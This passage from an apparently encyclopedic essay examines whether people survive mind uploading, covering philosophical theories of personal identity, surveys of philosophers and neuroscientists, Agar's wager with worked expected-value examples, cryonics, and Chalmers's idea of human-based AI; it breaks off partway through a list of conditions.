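But suppose that for a month before the switch, each device does half of its neuron's work instead of only observing. The switch then shuts off every neuron at once. By Weber's standard, the devices are already old parts, so Dave's brain should survive. It seems to follow that the speed of replacement doesn't matter in itself, only whether the new parts first worked together with the old neurons.

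The theory is also compatible with much of what Wiley and Koene say about distance. If the devices sent their calculations to processors in another building, those processors could presumably become old parts too, as long as they were doing the brain's work. Weber can agree that a few meters make no difference, but he disagrees with Wiley and Koene about whether a brain that never worked with Dave's neurons can be the same brain.

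Weber still has to say where Dave would stop surviving as the level of immanent causation falls. He suggests that a person survives completely above some threshold, and that borderline cases begin only below it. The threshold itself may have no exact location. Weber admits that this is unattractive, but nobody expects there to be an exact limit on how quickly a car or a tree can be repaired either.

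### Joining a brain to an artificial hemisphere

Masataka Watanabe, a neuroscientist at the University of Tokyo, has proposed a procedure in which biological and artificial parts work together without replacing neurons one at a time. It begins as a test of whether a machine is conscious. Watanabe takes the idea from Roger Sperry's observation that split-brain patients have two separate streams of consciousness (Watanabe 2014, *Turing Test for Machine Consciousness and the Chaotic Spatiotemporal Fluctuation Hypothesis*).

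Each hemisphere mainly handles the opposite half of the visual field. Watanabe wants to replace one hemisphere with an artificial one that contains a proposed mechanism for visual consciousness, then test whether the subject still sees that half. According to the laboratory's page at the University of Tokyo, the connection would run through the three bundles of fibers that link the hemispheres, the largest of which is the corpus callosum. A new kind of interface would read and write signals at the cut ends. Watanabe thinks a subject who then experiences the machine's half of the visual field must conclude that the machine has a stream of visual consciousness.

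That conclusion is too strong. People can see with an artificial retina, and nobody infers that the device is conscious. The remaining biological hemisphere might produce the whole experience from the signals it receives. Watanabe stresses that his interface, unlike current devices, would copy the natural connections between hemispheres. This improves the comparison with a second hemisphere, but the biological side would then receive its usual signals and give its usual reports whether or not the machine felt anything. Someone who thinks Joe could be wrong about his own experience will think the same about Watanabe's subject.

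A negative result might be more informative. If the interface worked but the subject reported being blind on one side, that would suggest the proposed mechanism was not enough for visual consciousness. Chalmers's thought experiments do not allow for such a result, because he assumes that the replacement does everything the neurons did.

Watanabe also wants to use the connection for uploading. ResearchPod's *Are we on the verge of uploading human consciousness?* describes the later steps. As the biological hemisphere recalled memories, naturally or through electrical stimulation, the artificial one would recall and store them too. Once enough memories had been transferred, the biological hemispheres would shut down. Consciousness would continue in two artificial hemispheres, which engineers would then join together.

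Wiley thinks that neuron-by-neuron replacement, if it is possible at all, may come centuries after scanning and copying, and that people who insist on it would die waiting. Watanabe gave a 2020 lecture with the ambitious title "Methods and Assumptions for Uploading Consciousness in 20 Years", announced in OIST's *Career Exploration* (2020). If Watanabe's method worked, these people might not have to choose between gradual replacement and scanning and copying.

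It would also have the features that matter to both Dainton and Weber. If the two sides share a stream of consciousness, Dave's experience already runs through the artificial hemispheres before he loses the biological ones. Since the artificial hemispheres have been doing part of his thinking, they could also count as old parts of his brain. This is similar to the case where the devices share the neurons' work for a month before the switch.

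The difficulty is that a connected brain can be divided. In a thought experiment from the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Would You Survive Brain Twinning?*, surgeons separate the two hemispheres of a dying patient, C, and connect each to an empty artificial hemisphere. They later join the artificial hemispheres to each other. This leaves three minds, one in each biological hemisphere and one in the artificial pair, or two minds if the surgeons also reconnect the biological hemispheres. They cannot all be C. The Centre compares this to an early embryo that splits into identical twins, and suggests asking whether what matters to C continues.

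Dainton's theory may allow a different answer. Some philosophers object that a system with the capacity for experience might produce several streams of consciousness at once, while a subject can surely have only one. Dainton replies that a subject could, in one sense, have several. According to Uzgalis, he also compares division to time travel. A time traveler who meets her younger self is presumably one person in two places. But unlike the time traveler, C's successors will never become one another, and each will soon have thoughts unknown to the others.

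For someone in C's position, the order of the last two steps could matter a great deal. If the biological hemispheres shut down while they are still connected, one stream of consciousness loses some parts and continues in the rest. If the surgeons cut the connection first, the biological hemispheres have their own stream, and someone who remembers agreeing to the procedure is still in the dying body.

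## Is there always a fact about whether you survive?

Suppose Dainton and Wiley both watch technicians upload Dave destructively. They agree that the scan destroyed his brain, a computer started running the upload, and DigiDave woke up with Dave's memories. They may also agree about what Dave felt before the scan and what DigiDave feels now. But Wiley would say that Dave is still alive, and Dainton would say that he is dead. Either one of them is wrong about something, or they are describing the same events in different words.

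### What full knowledge would leave open

Chalmers asks what you could work out if you knew the physical states and experiences of Dave and DigiDave at every moment, and how each physical state caused the next. On the *further-fact view*, you still could not work out whether Dave survived. Chalmers leaves out whether each experience flows into the next, because on a theory like Dainton's that would settle whether Dave survived.

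In *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, the philosopher Ralph Stefan Weir gives an example of why the view is attractive. Surgeons are about to replace half your brain with powerful silicon circuits. You are confident that someone will wake up with the other half and many of your traits, but you still want to know whether it will be you. It seems the answer must be yes or no, because either you or someone else will have the experience of waking up.

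We don't assume there is always a fact about whether a nation survives. A historian might know exactly which people, laws and customs England kept after 1066 and still hesitate to say whether it was the same nation. But she would have nothing left to discover, and would only have to decide how much continuity "the same nation" requires.

The further-fact view has a weaker and a stronger form. The weaker, *epistemological* form is only the claim that nobody could deduce facts about survival from the other facts. A materialist can accept this, because survival might still be entirely physical. The stronger, *ontological* form adds that nobody could deduce them because reality contains something more, such as a nonphysical self. Chalmers thinks that anyone who accepts the epistemological form should accept the ontological one too, as he does for consciousness, but his discussion of uploading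 does not rely on this.

Even if you had a nonphysical self, you would not know whether to upload, because that self might stay with your living brain or go wherever your memories continue. Biological and psychological theories would then be rival accounts of when a self persists, rather than of what survival is. In the 2009 survey of philosophers, 12 percent accepted or leaned toward a further-fact view. Of these, 33 percent thought teletransportation was survival and 47 percent thought it was death.

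### From Derek Parfit to Greta Garbo

Parfit argues against a further fact by imagining a series of operations on himself. In the first case, the surgeons do nothing. In the next, they replace a few of his cells with different ones, and the person who wakes up has some apparent memories of Greta Garbo's life and enjoys acting, which Parfit does not. They replace more cells in each later case. In the last, they destroy his brain and body and build a replica of Garbo, aged 30, out of new matter.

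The optimist and the pessimist disagree about whether Dave is still there after his hundred operations, but nobody thinks that the replica of Garbo is Parfit. If there is always a yes-or-no answer to whether the patient is Parfit, then somewhere in the series a few extra cells and one small change of character make the difference between his waking up and his ceasing to exist. No evidence could show where this happens. Parfit finds such a sharp line too hard to believe, and concludes that in the middle of the series it is an empty question whether the patient is him, as it can be an empty question whether a club is the one that existed years ago or a new one just like it.

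If a soul separate from the brain carried a person's mental life, there could be a sharp boundary between surviving and not surviving. Surgeons might find that replacing cells made no psychological difference until they reached some critical percentage, when the patient suddenly became a completely different person. But we have no evidence of anything like this, and we have good reason to think that mental life depends on the brain. Parfit argues that if we are not such separate entities, nothing could make a further fact about survival true.

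*The Further Fact View of Personal Identity* (2001), a doctoral dissertation, argues that a series like Parfit's plausibly contains a sharp borderline. Chalmers questions the rest of the argument. He says that Parfit appears to accept further facts about consciousness, and that a nonphysical self seems no harder to reconcile with science than those facts, provided that neither interferes with the laws of physics. Chalmers also sees no reason why such a self must survive either completely or not at all. If a stream of consciousness divided, for example, the person might survive as both successors, much as a worm can split in two.

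These replies show that Parfit has not refuted the view, but they also make it less attractive. If a self can survive partially or divide, then even on this view there might be no yes-or-no answer to whether someone survives having half their brain replaced. And if the self has no effect on anything physical, nobody could find out where it went.

### Survival in the Garden of Eden

Chalmers calls the kind of survival we instinctively believe in *Edenic*. Eden is the world as our experience and intuitions present it, where a tomato has a simple, primitive redness. Edenic survival is similarly primitive. It is the fact that some future person will be you, and it does not consist in any further fact, such as that person having your memories or your brain.

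Most of us no longer believe in Edenic color, but we still call tomatoes red. Chalmers says we now use "red" for whatever causes the right experiences in us. He suspects that we will have to give up believing in Edenic survival too.

This may seem odd, since Chalmers believes that consciousness is a further fact. He explains that consciousness is a datum, something we are certain of, whereas we are not certain that we last through time in the Edenic sense. This seems right. You can't seriously doubt that you are having an experience now. But your belief that you are the person who ate your breakfast relies on memory, and someone who came into existence a second ago with all your memories would believe it just as firmly.

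The contrast is less clear over very short periods. When you hear one note give way to another, you seem to be directly aware of having heard both. In a footnote, Chalmers mentions a mixed view, which he has some sympathy with but doesn't endorse, that a person survives in the Edenic sense only as long as a stream of consciousness lasts. If this view were true, falling asleep that night would threaten Dave's survival more than a gradual upload during which he stayed awake.

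According to Awret, Chalmers concludes that a further-fact view is justified for consciousness but probably not for identity. Chalmers is more cautious in his 2010 article, where he says that a further-fact view of survival could be true and that nothing we know rules it out. By 2012 he was somewhat more sympathetic to the alternative.

### Uploading and waking up

On the *deflationary view*, nobody has Edenic survival. DigiDave has certain causal and psychological relations to Dave and lacks certain biological ones, and there is no further fact about what happened to Dave. Chalmers thinks that someone who accepts this will naturally be a pluralist, holding that each of these relations gives us some reason to care about the people who come after us, but that none of them is *the* relation of survival. Parfit gives special importance to relation R, but Chalmers sees no clear reason to single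 it out once we have given up Edenic survival.

On the deflationary view, the person who wakes up in your bed tomorrow will have your brain and your memories but will not be you in the Edenic sense. An upload would also have your memories, drawn from your life, but not your brain. Chalmers concludes that uploading "is not much worse than waking up", since the missing biological connection makes at most a small difference in value.

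He is right that losing your brain can't take away Edenic survival if you never had it. But losing your brain could still be a serious loss. If there is no Edenic survival, whatever makes waking up tomorrow valuable must come from the other relations, and a biological theorist can say that most of it comes from the brain. The deflationary view turns the dispute about uploading into one about what to value, but doesn't settle it in favor of uploading.

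Chalmers partly allows for this. He thinks our present values may give physical and biological continuity some extra weight, so that BioDave has a stronger claim than DigiDave to be Dave. But people might come to value BioDave and DigiDave equally, and he does not know whether there is an objective answer about which values are correct.

### Should you care about your future self?

In his 2012 reply, Chalmers distinguishes two versions of the deflationary view. On the *moderate* version, which he attributes to Parfit, memory, causation and other such connections give you some reason to be especially concerned about your own future. On the *extreme* version, they give you no reason, and you just happen to care more about some future people than others, which is irrational or, at best, neither rational nor irrational.

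Chalmers finds the extreme version more counterintuitive but also more consistent. He reasons that we care about memory and continuity because we take them as signs that a future person will be us in the Edenic sense. If there is no Edenic survival, they can't be signs of it, and it is hard to see why they should still matter so much.

Philosophers disagree about this kind of reasoning. Weir discusses an argument by Ernest Sosa about someone who loves cubes but doesn't care about solids with six square faces. When this person learns that a cube is a solid with six square faces, they should start to value such solids, not stop valuing cubes. Sosa thinks that someone who learns that survival is only psychological continuity should likewise start to value psychological continuity.

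Weir replies with a different example. Suppose you value amethyst because you think it magically prevents drunkenness, and then learn that it is only violet quartz. You could reasonably stop valuing it. This comparison is closer because the deflationary view also corrects a mistake, in this case about survival, whereas Sosa's cube lover was not mistaken about what cubes could do.

But the amethyst example assumes that our concern for ourselves rests on a belief. A small child is afraid of being hurt long before having any opinion about personal identity. If the concern comes first and the belief in Edenic survival comes later, giving up the belief might leave the concern much as it was. That would help explain why Chalmers finds the concern "impossible to abandon", though it would not show that the concern is justified. He expects the concern will always work in our lives like other desires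 that have no rational basis.

On the extreme version, the value of uploading depends on what people come to care about. Chalmers says that if we come to care about our future uploads as we now care about our future biological selves, uploading will be on a par with ordinary survival. Two people who know all the facts could differ over whether to look forward to uploading or dread it, without either being mistaken.

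Weir, by contrast, sees little appeal in leaving behind a digital successor if survival is nothing deep, and would rather live on by having children and writing philosophy articles. But the deflationary view, if true, also applies to the person who will wake up in his bed tomorrow. It may give him less reason to want any future at all, but it does not by itself give him a reason to prefer a biological future to a digital one.

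### Blackmore and the washing-up

Blackmore accepts that nobody survives from one moment to the next. She finds the idea "liberating and thrilling" because the self that seems so important to her now will soon be gone, along with its fears and troubles. She presents this as a disagreement with Chalmers, who called the idea that nobody survives the pessimistic way of putting the deflationary view. But he also offered an optimistic way of putting it, that life does not need Edenic survival to be worth living, so their views are fairly similar.

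She considers whether to drink a last glass of wine that will give someone else a headache in the morning, and whether to leave that person the washing-up. She thinks she has good reasons not to, because she would like people in general to be happy, she can easily help her future selves, and only they can finish her projects. Partway through the article she gazes out of the window, and a "new me" comes back to the desk and thanks an earlier one for the coffee. Chalmers thinks she expresses the extreme view nicely. Her reasons for looking after her future selves fit that view because they don't require any of those selves to be her.

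Some critics have been impatient with this view. Mind Matters' *Interview With a Woman (or Women) Formerly Called Susan Blackmore* (2020) presents Blackmore as an example of the "New Age gibberish" in modern philosophy of mind. The joke in its title rests on the everyday objection that if no self lasts, nobody alive today wrote Blackmore's earlier books, and it is unclear who should receive the royalties.

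Blackmore answers a similar complaint about her use of the word "I" by saying that her opinions persist because her body persists, with its memories, habits and training, and each new self holds them. The same answer works for royalties, since a publisher can have a contract with a human being who lives for decades, however many selves come and go.

But this answer raises the harder question of why Blackmore is not simply that human being. If she is, the woman who wakes up with the headache will be her. To avoid this conclusion, she has to use "me" for the short-lived self having an experience now, not for the woman who has the body. She can choose to speak that way, but on the deflationary view as Chalmers defines it, there is no deep fact about whether the later self is her, so "she won't be me" is no more accurate than "she will be me".

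Her reasons for caring also seem too general. A wish for everyone to be happy applies to strangers as much as to tomorrow's self, so it doesn't explain why most people would fear their own torture far more than a stranger's. Blackmore could reply that this fear comes from the illusion of a lasting self. She reports that after many years of practice it seems quite natural to her to care for her future selves as other people, which shows that someone can live with the view but not that it is true.

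She doubts that uploading is likely. She expects people to merge gradually with machines, and thinks they have already begun to, through their phones and search engines. If the machinery can construct short-lived selves as brains do, life will seem to those selves much as it seems to us. Some might be spread across many computers and still imagine they were single, continuing beings. She thinks it is more important to ask whether they will be happy than whether any of them will be her.

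### What the views imply for uploading

The table gives Chalmers's verdicts under the further-fact view and the deflationary views, and what follows from Blackmore's position. Each entry assumes that the upload is conscious.

| View | A night's sleep | Gradual uploading | Destructive uploading | Reconstructive uploading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Further-fact | Presumably survival, though the other facts don't prove it | Probably survival | Unclear | Unclear |
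| Moderate deflationary | Not Edenic survival, but good enough | Close to as good as ordinary survival | Reasonably close to as good | Reasonably close to as good |
| Extreme deflationary | No special reason to care who wakes up, though we do | On a par with sleep if we come to care about it equally | The same | The same |
| Blackmore | The self does not last the night | No self lasts through it | No self lasts through it | No self lasts through it |

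The entry for gradual uploading on the further-fact view is probably too favorable. Chalmers bases it on the unbroken stream of consciousness, and in 2012 he became less sure that such a stream always has a single subject. Weir also objects to the argument in which Dave's brain is replaced 1 percent at a time. He thinks he could survive having 1 percent of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, but not having all of it replaced by Lego. Unlike Lego, the silicon circuits do the work of the old tissue, but this difference answers his objection only if continuity of function is enough to preserve a person. On the further-fact view, knowing that the function continued would not settle whether Dave survived.

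### Einstein's records

The views differ most clearly about reconstructive uploading, because the original brain and stream of consciousness may both be long gone, and only information connects the person with the upload. Chalmers imagines a superintelligence that builds a functional isomorph of Einstein from records. An optimist would say that Einstein has woken from something like a long coma, while a pessimist would say that this is at best a copy of him.

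The case is harder if Chalmers has an exact twin whose brain scan is identical to his. Suppose both have died and a technician runs one of the two files. On the further-fact view, there is a fact about whether the person who wakes up is Chalmers, the twin or somebody new. But asking the upload would not help, because he would say the same things about himself in each case.

Some transhumanists hope that a superintelligent AI could tell us which procedures preserve a person. Weir replies that no amount of computing power would let the AI deduce an answer that the physical and psychological facts leave open. It would need new data about the movements of souls, or of whatever else makes someone the same person, and nobody knows how to collect such data. Religious believers, by contrast, can trust God to bring back the right person.

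The deflationary view holds that there is no hidden fact to discover, but its moderate version has a problem. An upload would have Parfit's relation R to Chalmers if it were made from his scan, but not if it were made from the twin's. The choice between two identical files would therefore determine whether Chalmers gets something about as good as survival or gets nothing.

A pluralist could reply that similarity also matters, so Chalmers gets part of what he cares about whichever file the technician opens. But this reply faces the same objection as Walker's account of types, because Chalmers would also keep part of what he cares about if someone killed him and spared the twin.

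The extreme version avoids the problem because it gives no weight to any of these relations, which supports Chalmers's preference for it. It also leaves him no rational basis for special concern that the technician should open his own file, or either file.

Real twins have different memories, so their scans would differ. Incomplete records are a more realistic problem. A superintelligence that had only Einstein's letters and photographs would have to invent many of his memories, as the diary-trained model does, so even the psychological relation would hold only in part. Chalmers's claim that reconstructive uploading may be reasonably close to as good as ordinary survival is plausible for someone who left detailed brain scans, but much less so for someone who left only letters.

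## Should someone who is unsure of the answers upload?

Anyone who gets the chance to upload will probably have to decide before philosophers agree about consciousness and identity. They could look at what informed people believe, and they could weigh what they might gain against the risk of dying.

### What philosophers believe

The 2009 survey that Chalmers cites included a question about teletransportation but none about uploading. Of the philosophers surveyed, 38 percent thought that teletransportation was survival and 31 percent thought that it was death, and their answers largely followed their theories of identity.

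A larger survey in 2020 did include a question about uploading, described as the replacement of a brain by a digital emulation. Of the roughly 1,000 philosophers who answered, 54 percent accepted or leaned toward the view that this is death, and 27.5 percent that it is survival. For teletransportation, the 2020 figures were 40 percent for death and 35 percent for survival. (They are not directly comparable with those from 2009, because the later survey covered a much broader group and the organizers counted answers differently.)

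Philosophers are more pessimistic about uploading than about teletransportation, presumably in part because they doubt whether an emulation would be conscious. When the organizers asked whether some future AI systems will be conscious, 39 percent said yes or leaned that way, and 27 percent said no. The uploading question also did not distinguish gradual replacement from scanning, so someone like Weber, who is optimistic about only one of them, had no simple way to answer it.

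These numbers are a good reason not to be nearly certain of either answer, since many people who have studied the question disagree. But the fact that 27.5 percent of philosophers lean toward survival doesn't mean an upload has a 27.5 percent chance of being you.

### Experiments with the public

*What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies with 952 participants. The participants read about a scientist who injects himself with tiny machines that replace his neurons one at a time and copy each neuron's functioning to a computer. The machines then shut down, his body falls limp, and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants rated how far they agreed with statements such as "What the scientist did should be illegal".

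In a pilot study of 268 Americans, people who placed a high value on purity condemned the scientist more, and science fiction fans condemned him less. A study of 160 visitors to a public library in Finland found the same two patterns. The Finnish participants read different versions of the story, in which the scientist's mind went into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. The destination made no detectable difference, but with about 40 people per version, the study could easily have missed a small one.

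Across the studies, people who condemned suicide were more accepting of uploading, which suggests that they didn't think the scientist had killed himself. But participants were told that he wakes up in the computer, so they never had to decide whether he would survive. The studies measured moral approval, and someone could approve of uploading as a personal choice while thinking it fatal.

*Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* used a similar story and linked approval of uploading to beliefs about the afterlife and the meaning of life. The researchers had the scientist's body die so that participants would not think there were two copies of one mind. This also kept participants from considering a case like BioDave and DigiDave, the source of much of the pessimism about uploading.

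Other experiments have tested people's judgments about survival directly, but not about uploading. *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* describes one by Nichols and Bruno, based on Bernard Williams's puzzle about torture and body-swapping. Participants used a scale from 0 to 9 to say whether a patient survived a transfer to a new body. The average was 5.95 if the patient's memories and character were transferred too, and 4.09 if they weren't. Psychological continuity mattered to people, but both averages are close to the middle of the scale.

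The paper also reports new experiments and concludes that most people think survival requires very little. If so, many of them might count an upload as survival. But these questions are hard to ask. In the first experiment, the researchers excluded 784 of 1,517 participants for leaving questions unanswered or failing checks of attention or comprehension.

Even enthusiasts disagree about uploading. In a poll of more than 800 transhumanists by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the favorite way to extend life was to upload a "mindfile" into a cyborg, according to the institute's *"MindFile-Uploaded-into-Cyborg" is our Favorite Life-Extending Option*. But one respondent wrote that they would accept gradual replacement only if their consciousness was continuous, and that in most of the other scenarios they would be dead and a replica would carry on in their place.

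### What neuroscientists expect

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, asked 312 neuroscientists to imagine a laboratory animal's brain preserved under ideal conditions by aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, which fixes the brain chemically and then stores it at a very low temperature. The neuroscientists estimated the probability that someone could, in theory, use the brain to build an emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memories in its behavior. The median estimate was 40 percent, rising to 62 percent if researchers had also made detailed recordings of the animal's brain cells before preservation.

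Participants disagreed a lot, which the medians don't show. The median probability they gave for decoding at least some memories from such a brain was 41 percent, but their answers clustered around 10 and 75 percent. This median is also oddly close to the one for a full emulation, which would need far more information. Many of the answers were probably rough guesses, and some participants described theirs as "wild speculation".

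Only 12 percent of the invited memory specialists and 7 percent of the other invited neuroscientists responded, and one author works for a foundation devoted to biostasis, the preservation of people for possible revival. More importantly, the survey defined an emulation by its causal structure and behavior, so a neuroscientist could answer 100 percent and still believe the emulation would feel nothing or would be a different animal.

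### Would living among uploads settle the question?

Chalmers expects that living among partial uploads would convince most people that those who upload survive and remain conscious. He thinks the belief that the procedure secretly kills people would come to seem "faintly ridiculous".

He may well be right about what people would believe, but uploads would say that they were still there whether or not they had survived. So someone who thought the chance of survival was 48 percent should still think so after meeting a million uploads who say they survived.

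Seth and Godfrey-Smith doubt that silicon could do a neuron's job well enough. If surgeons replaced half of someone's brain with silicon and the person went on thinking and acting normally, that doubt would be much weaker, and anyone who had hesitated to upload because of it could reasonably become more confident.

The patient's own experience would not help much either. Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, compares gradual replacement with Alzheimer's disease. People with Alzheimer's tend to notice what they have lost when they fail at something they used to do easily. If silicon cannot think, someone with more and more implants would also be losing their mind, but they would get no warning because they would never fail at anything.

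### Agar's wager

Nicholas Agar argues that uncertainty is itself a reason to refuse to upload. He first made the argument in his book *Humanity's End* and later debated it with Neil Levy in the journal *AI and Society* (Philosophical Disquisitions, *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?*, 2014).

He calls it *Searle's Wager*, after Blaise Pascal's argument that it is worth believing in God even if God probably does not exist, because the reward if he does is infinite. John Searle's part in it comes from his *Chinese room*. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rule book that tells him which Chinese characters to write in reply to others. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Searle concludes that computers, which also manipulate symbols by rules, do not understand anything. Agar does not claim that Searle is right, only that he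 might be. There are then four possible outcomes:

| | If Kurzweil is right and the upload is you and conscious | If Searle is right and the upload cannot think |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You refuse | You live, with the enhancements that a biological brain allows | You live, with the same enhancements |
| You upload and destroy your brain | You live, with much greater enhancements | You are dead, and an unconscious machine has replaced you |

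Gradual uploading doesn't avoid the bet. Agar considers a person uploaded once electronic circuits replace neurons as the main basis of their mind. He is happy for people to replace peripheral parts of the brain, such as some that process vision.

Unlike Pascal, Agar doesn't rely on an infinite payoff, so the probabilities matter. He suggests that even someone who is 80 percent confident that computers can think should refuse to upload, for two reasons.

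Agar argues that people deciding whether to upload would have a lot to lose. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey expects medicine to reach a point where new treatments add years to people's lives faster than the years pass. Agar assumes only that this will probably happen before uploading, which requires a complete understanding of the brain, and not that de Grey is right about when. People facing the decision would then be healthy and could look forward to perhaps a thousand years of biological life.

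Someone who is unsure would also have less to gain from uploading than it seems. Most people would rather have a one-in-ten chance of $1 million than a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although both are worth $100,000 on average, because the first million buys most of what they want. Similarly, modest enhancements would let people live much longer, stay healthy and learn languages easily, and few people have desires that only an upload could satisfy. Radical enhancement might even take away desires that they value. Agar thinks most parents would find no longer caring about their children as chilling as being unable to protect them.

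The point about desires is weaker than it looks, because a ten-year-old has few desires that only adult life can satisfy, but growing up is still worth a great deal to them. Agar's worry about losing one's attachments is more serious, but it applies to enhancement in general, and someone could upload without becoming a million times more intelligent.

### Replies to the wager

In *Searle's Wager*, Levy objects that no one can follow the principle "avoid anything that might kill you", because too many actions might, including crossing a road and staying at home. He doesn't argue that uploading is a good idea, and IEET describes him as agnostic about whether it is.

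The objection works if Agar means that any chance of death rules out uploading, and he sometimes writes as if he does. But he also says that a tiny probability would not be enough to rule it out, and he compares what people would gain with what they would lose. On that reading, uploading differs from crossing a road because the chance of death is perhaps one in five rather than one in many millions.

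On this reading, Agar's conclusion depends on numbers that he does not give. If uploading has an 80 percent chance of success, it is the better bet, on average, whenever an uploaded life is worth more than 1/0.8 = 1.25 times a biological one. Agar's conclusion therefore holds only if the advantage of uploading is quite small.

In another way, his table makes uploading look safer than it is, because it leaves out the possibility that the upload is conscious but is somebody else, which is what pessimists such as Corabi and Schneider fear. He probably also underestimated support for Searle's Chinese room argument, since he suspected that a poll of philosophers of mind would show some hostility to it. In the 2020 survey of philosophers in general, 67 percent said that the Chinese room does not understand Chinese and 18 percent said that it does. Many of the 67 percent may still think that a brain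 emulation would be conscious, because a man with a rule book is organized very differently from a brain.

### A worked example

The numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose you think there is an 80 percent chance that the upload will be conscious, and a 60 percent chance that it will be you if it is conscious. The chance of success is then

0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

Let continued biological life be worth 1 and death 0, and let V be the value of a successful upload. Uploading is better on average if

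0.48V > 1, or V > 2.1 (approximately)

So you should upload only if you think life as an upload would be worth more than about 2.1 times the biological life you would give up. The threshold changes with the assumptions:

| Situation | How much success must be worth |
| --- | --- |
| Failure is no worse than death | More than 2.1 times biological life |
| Failure is as bad as biological life is good | More than 3.2 times |
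| One in 100 surviving uploads suffers a fate 100 times as bad as biological life is good | More than 3.1 times |
| The method raises the chance that the upload is you from 60 to 90 percent | More than 1.4 times |
| You are dying and have no alternative | Anything above zero, if failure is no worse than death |

You might consider a failed upload worse than death if, for example, you hated the idea of an unconscious machine deceiving your family. But the worst outcomes involve successful uploading. In a LessWrong thread about Agar's paper, also titled *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, one contributor passes on the worry that a sadist could copy your upload millions of times and torture the copies for what would feel to them like ages. From a self-interested point of view, this is a danger only if the upload is conscious and is you, so it makes success less attractive.

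That has a surprising result for someone who is dying. If there is a chance *a* that a surviving upload will be abused, and abuse would be as bad as −L, then uploading is worthwhile if

0.48 × [(1 − a)V − aL] > 0

If you have nothing left to lose, the choice to upload depends on how well your life would go if you survived. As long as there is some chance of survival, it doesn't matter how likely the upload is to be conscious or to be you.

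The fourth row is relevant to Chalmers's view that gradual uploading is the safest method. If he is right, even someone who would refuse a scan might reasonably accept gradual replacement, provided the surgery itself was not too dangerous.

Placing no limit on the value of success has much more extreme results. Suppose a million years as an upload is worth ten thousand times as much as a hundred years of biological life. Then even a procedure with a one-in-5,000 chance of success is a good bet for a healthy person. If success is infinitely valuable, any chance of it is enough to favor uploading, as in Pascal's wager. But refusing today also leaves some chance of uploading later, so both choices have infinite expected value and the calculation can't rank them. Most people would probably take this as a reason to limit the value they place on success. Not everyone wants to live forever, either.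 In the 2020 survey, 45 percent of the philosophers who answered would choose immortality and 41 percent would not.

Another contributor to the LessWrong thread thinks it is confused to ask how likely you are to "really go on". On the deflationary view, this is right, because there is no hidden fact for the 60 percent to be about. But the 60 percent can instead measure how much you care about a conscious upload's future compared with your own, and the threshold is still about 2.1.

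### Waiting

The example assumes that a healthy person must choose between uploading now and never uploading. If they could wait until they were dying, they might have both a biological life and a chance at an uploaded one.

Suppose you have a 90 percent chance of getting to upload at the end of your biological life. The other 10 percent covers sudden accidents and diseases that destroy the brain first. Uploading now is worth 0.48V, and waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.48V. Uploading now is better only if

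0.048V > 1, or V > 21 (approximately)

The threshold is now ten times higher. This seems a better argument for refusing than Agar's, because it does not require the benefits of uploading to be small. But it assumes that an uploaded life is worth about the same whenever it begins. Someone who wants to upload to keep up with much faster machines might reject that assumption, because the world could change beyond recognition while they wait.

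### Preserving a brain

People who are dying now can't upload, but some can arrange for *cryonics*, the storage of a brain or whole body at a very low temperature shortly after death. Chalmers points out that this already makes the philosophical questions practical, since anyone with enough money or suitable insurance can sign up. Nobody knows whether current methods preserve enough information.

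The chance of success is smaller than for uploading itself because more things have to go right. Take the neuroscientists' median of 40 percent for whether a well-preserved brain would be enough, and assume, again only as an illustration, a 25 percent chance that an organization keeps the brain safe and someone eventually runs the emulation. The overall chance is

0.4 × 0.25 × 0.48 ≈ 0.05

Even 5 percent is probably optimistic. The 40 percent was for ideal preservation, but a human brain usually deteriorates for a while after blood stops flowing. The brain might also have to be stored for a long time, since the median respondent gave even odds that the first human would be emulated by about 2125. A dying person loses no years of life by taking this chance, but spends money that could go to their family.

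Someone who is unsure also has to decide what they want done with their brain. Even a pessimist about uploading could hope to survive being revived, but a destructive scan would make revival impossible. If the two kinds of life are equally good and scanning has a 48 percent chance of preserving you, waiting for revival is better only if you think it has more than a 48 percent chance of ever happening. A firm pessimist should always wait. Someone who agrees with Weber might ask to be revived first and then undergo gradual replacement.

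The method used to preserve a brain can settle this question in advance. Aldehydes hold the brain's structure in place for a scan by binding its proteins together, but this binding would be extremely hard to reverse to revive the tissue. A pessimist about uploading therefore has a reason to avoid them, even if they preserve more detail.

If scanning did not damage the brain, technicians could make a series of uploads as the technology improved, and revive the brain later. Chalmers notes that an optimist might regard this as fission, while a pessimist might say that only the revived person was the original. It seems sensible for someone who is unsure to allow such scans but insist that the brain be kept.

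The instructions could also cover hardware. Someone who doubts that a program on an ordinary computer would be conscious could ask for a *neuromorphic* computer, built to work more like a network of neurons. *Biostasis*, a research roadmap on preserving and reviving people, mentions that an emulation might require such hardware.

A dying person's decision depends so much on how life as an upload would go that their most important instructions may be about who can run or copy them, and when to stop running them. But it is hard to get anyone to follow those instructions a century later. Chalmers has a similar problem with reconstructive uploading, because future people may not want to bring everyone back. He considers leaving money in a bank account to pay them, but doubts that it would still be worth anything after an intelligence explosion. Instead, he plans to keep writing about uploading,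 hoping that someone will reconstruct him "if only to prove me wrong".

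## Can uploading secure humans a place beside superintelligent AI?

Under Chalmers' plan, humans would live beside superintelligent machines by becoming superintelligent machines themselves. Anyone alive when the technology arrives would upload gradually and then enhance the upload. Those who had already died would have to hope that a superintelligence reconstructed them from records and enhanced the result.

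Chalmers also thinks it might be safer if the first machines to surpass humans were emulated or enhanced humans, which he calls *human-based AI*. Emulated people would probably keep the basic values of the people they came from. Human values are imperfect, since we desire some things we would rather not, but at least we understand their faults. This path might also let some of us survive into a world of superintelligence. He is arguing from self-interest, and he finds the moral case less clear, because someone could reasonably prefer to create an objectively better species.

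Safety and survival make different demands. An unconscious emulation that worked exactly like your brain would still act on your values, and so would a conscious one that was somebody else. Uploads could therefore make the world safer even if nobody survived the procedure. For integration to preserve people as well, four things have to be true:

1. The technology arrives in time.
2. Uploads are conscious.
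3. A person survives both uploading and the enhancement that follows.
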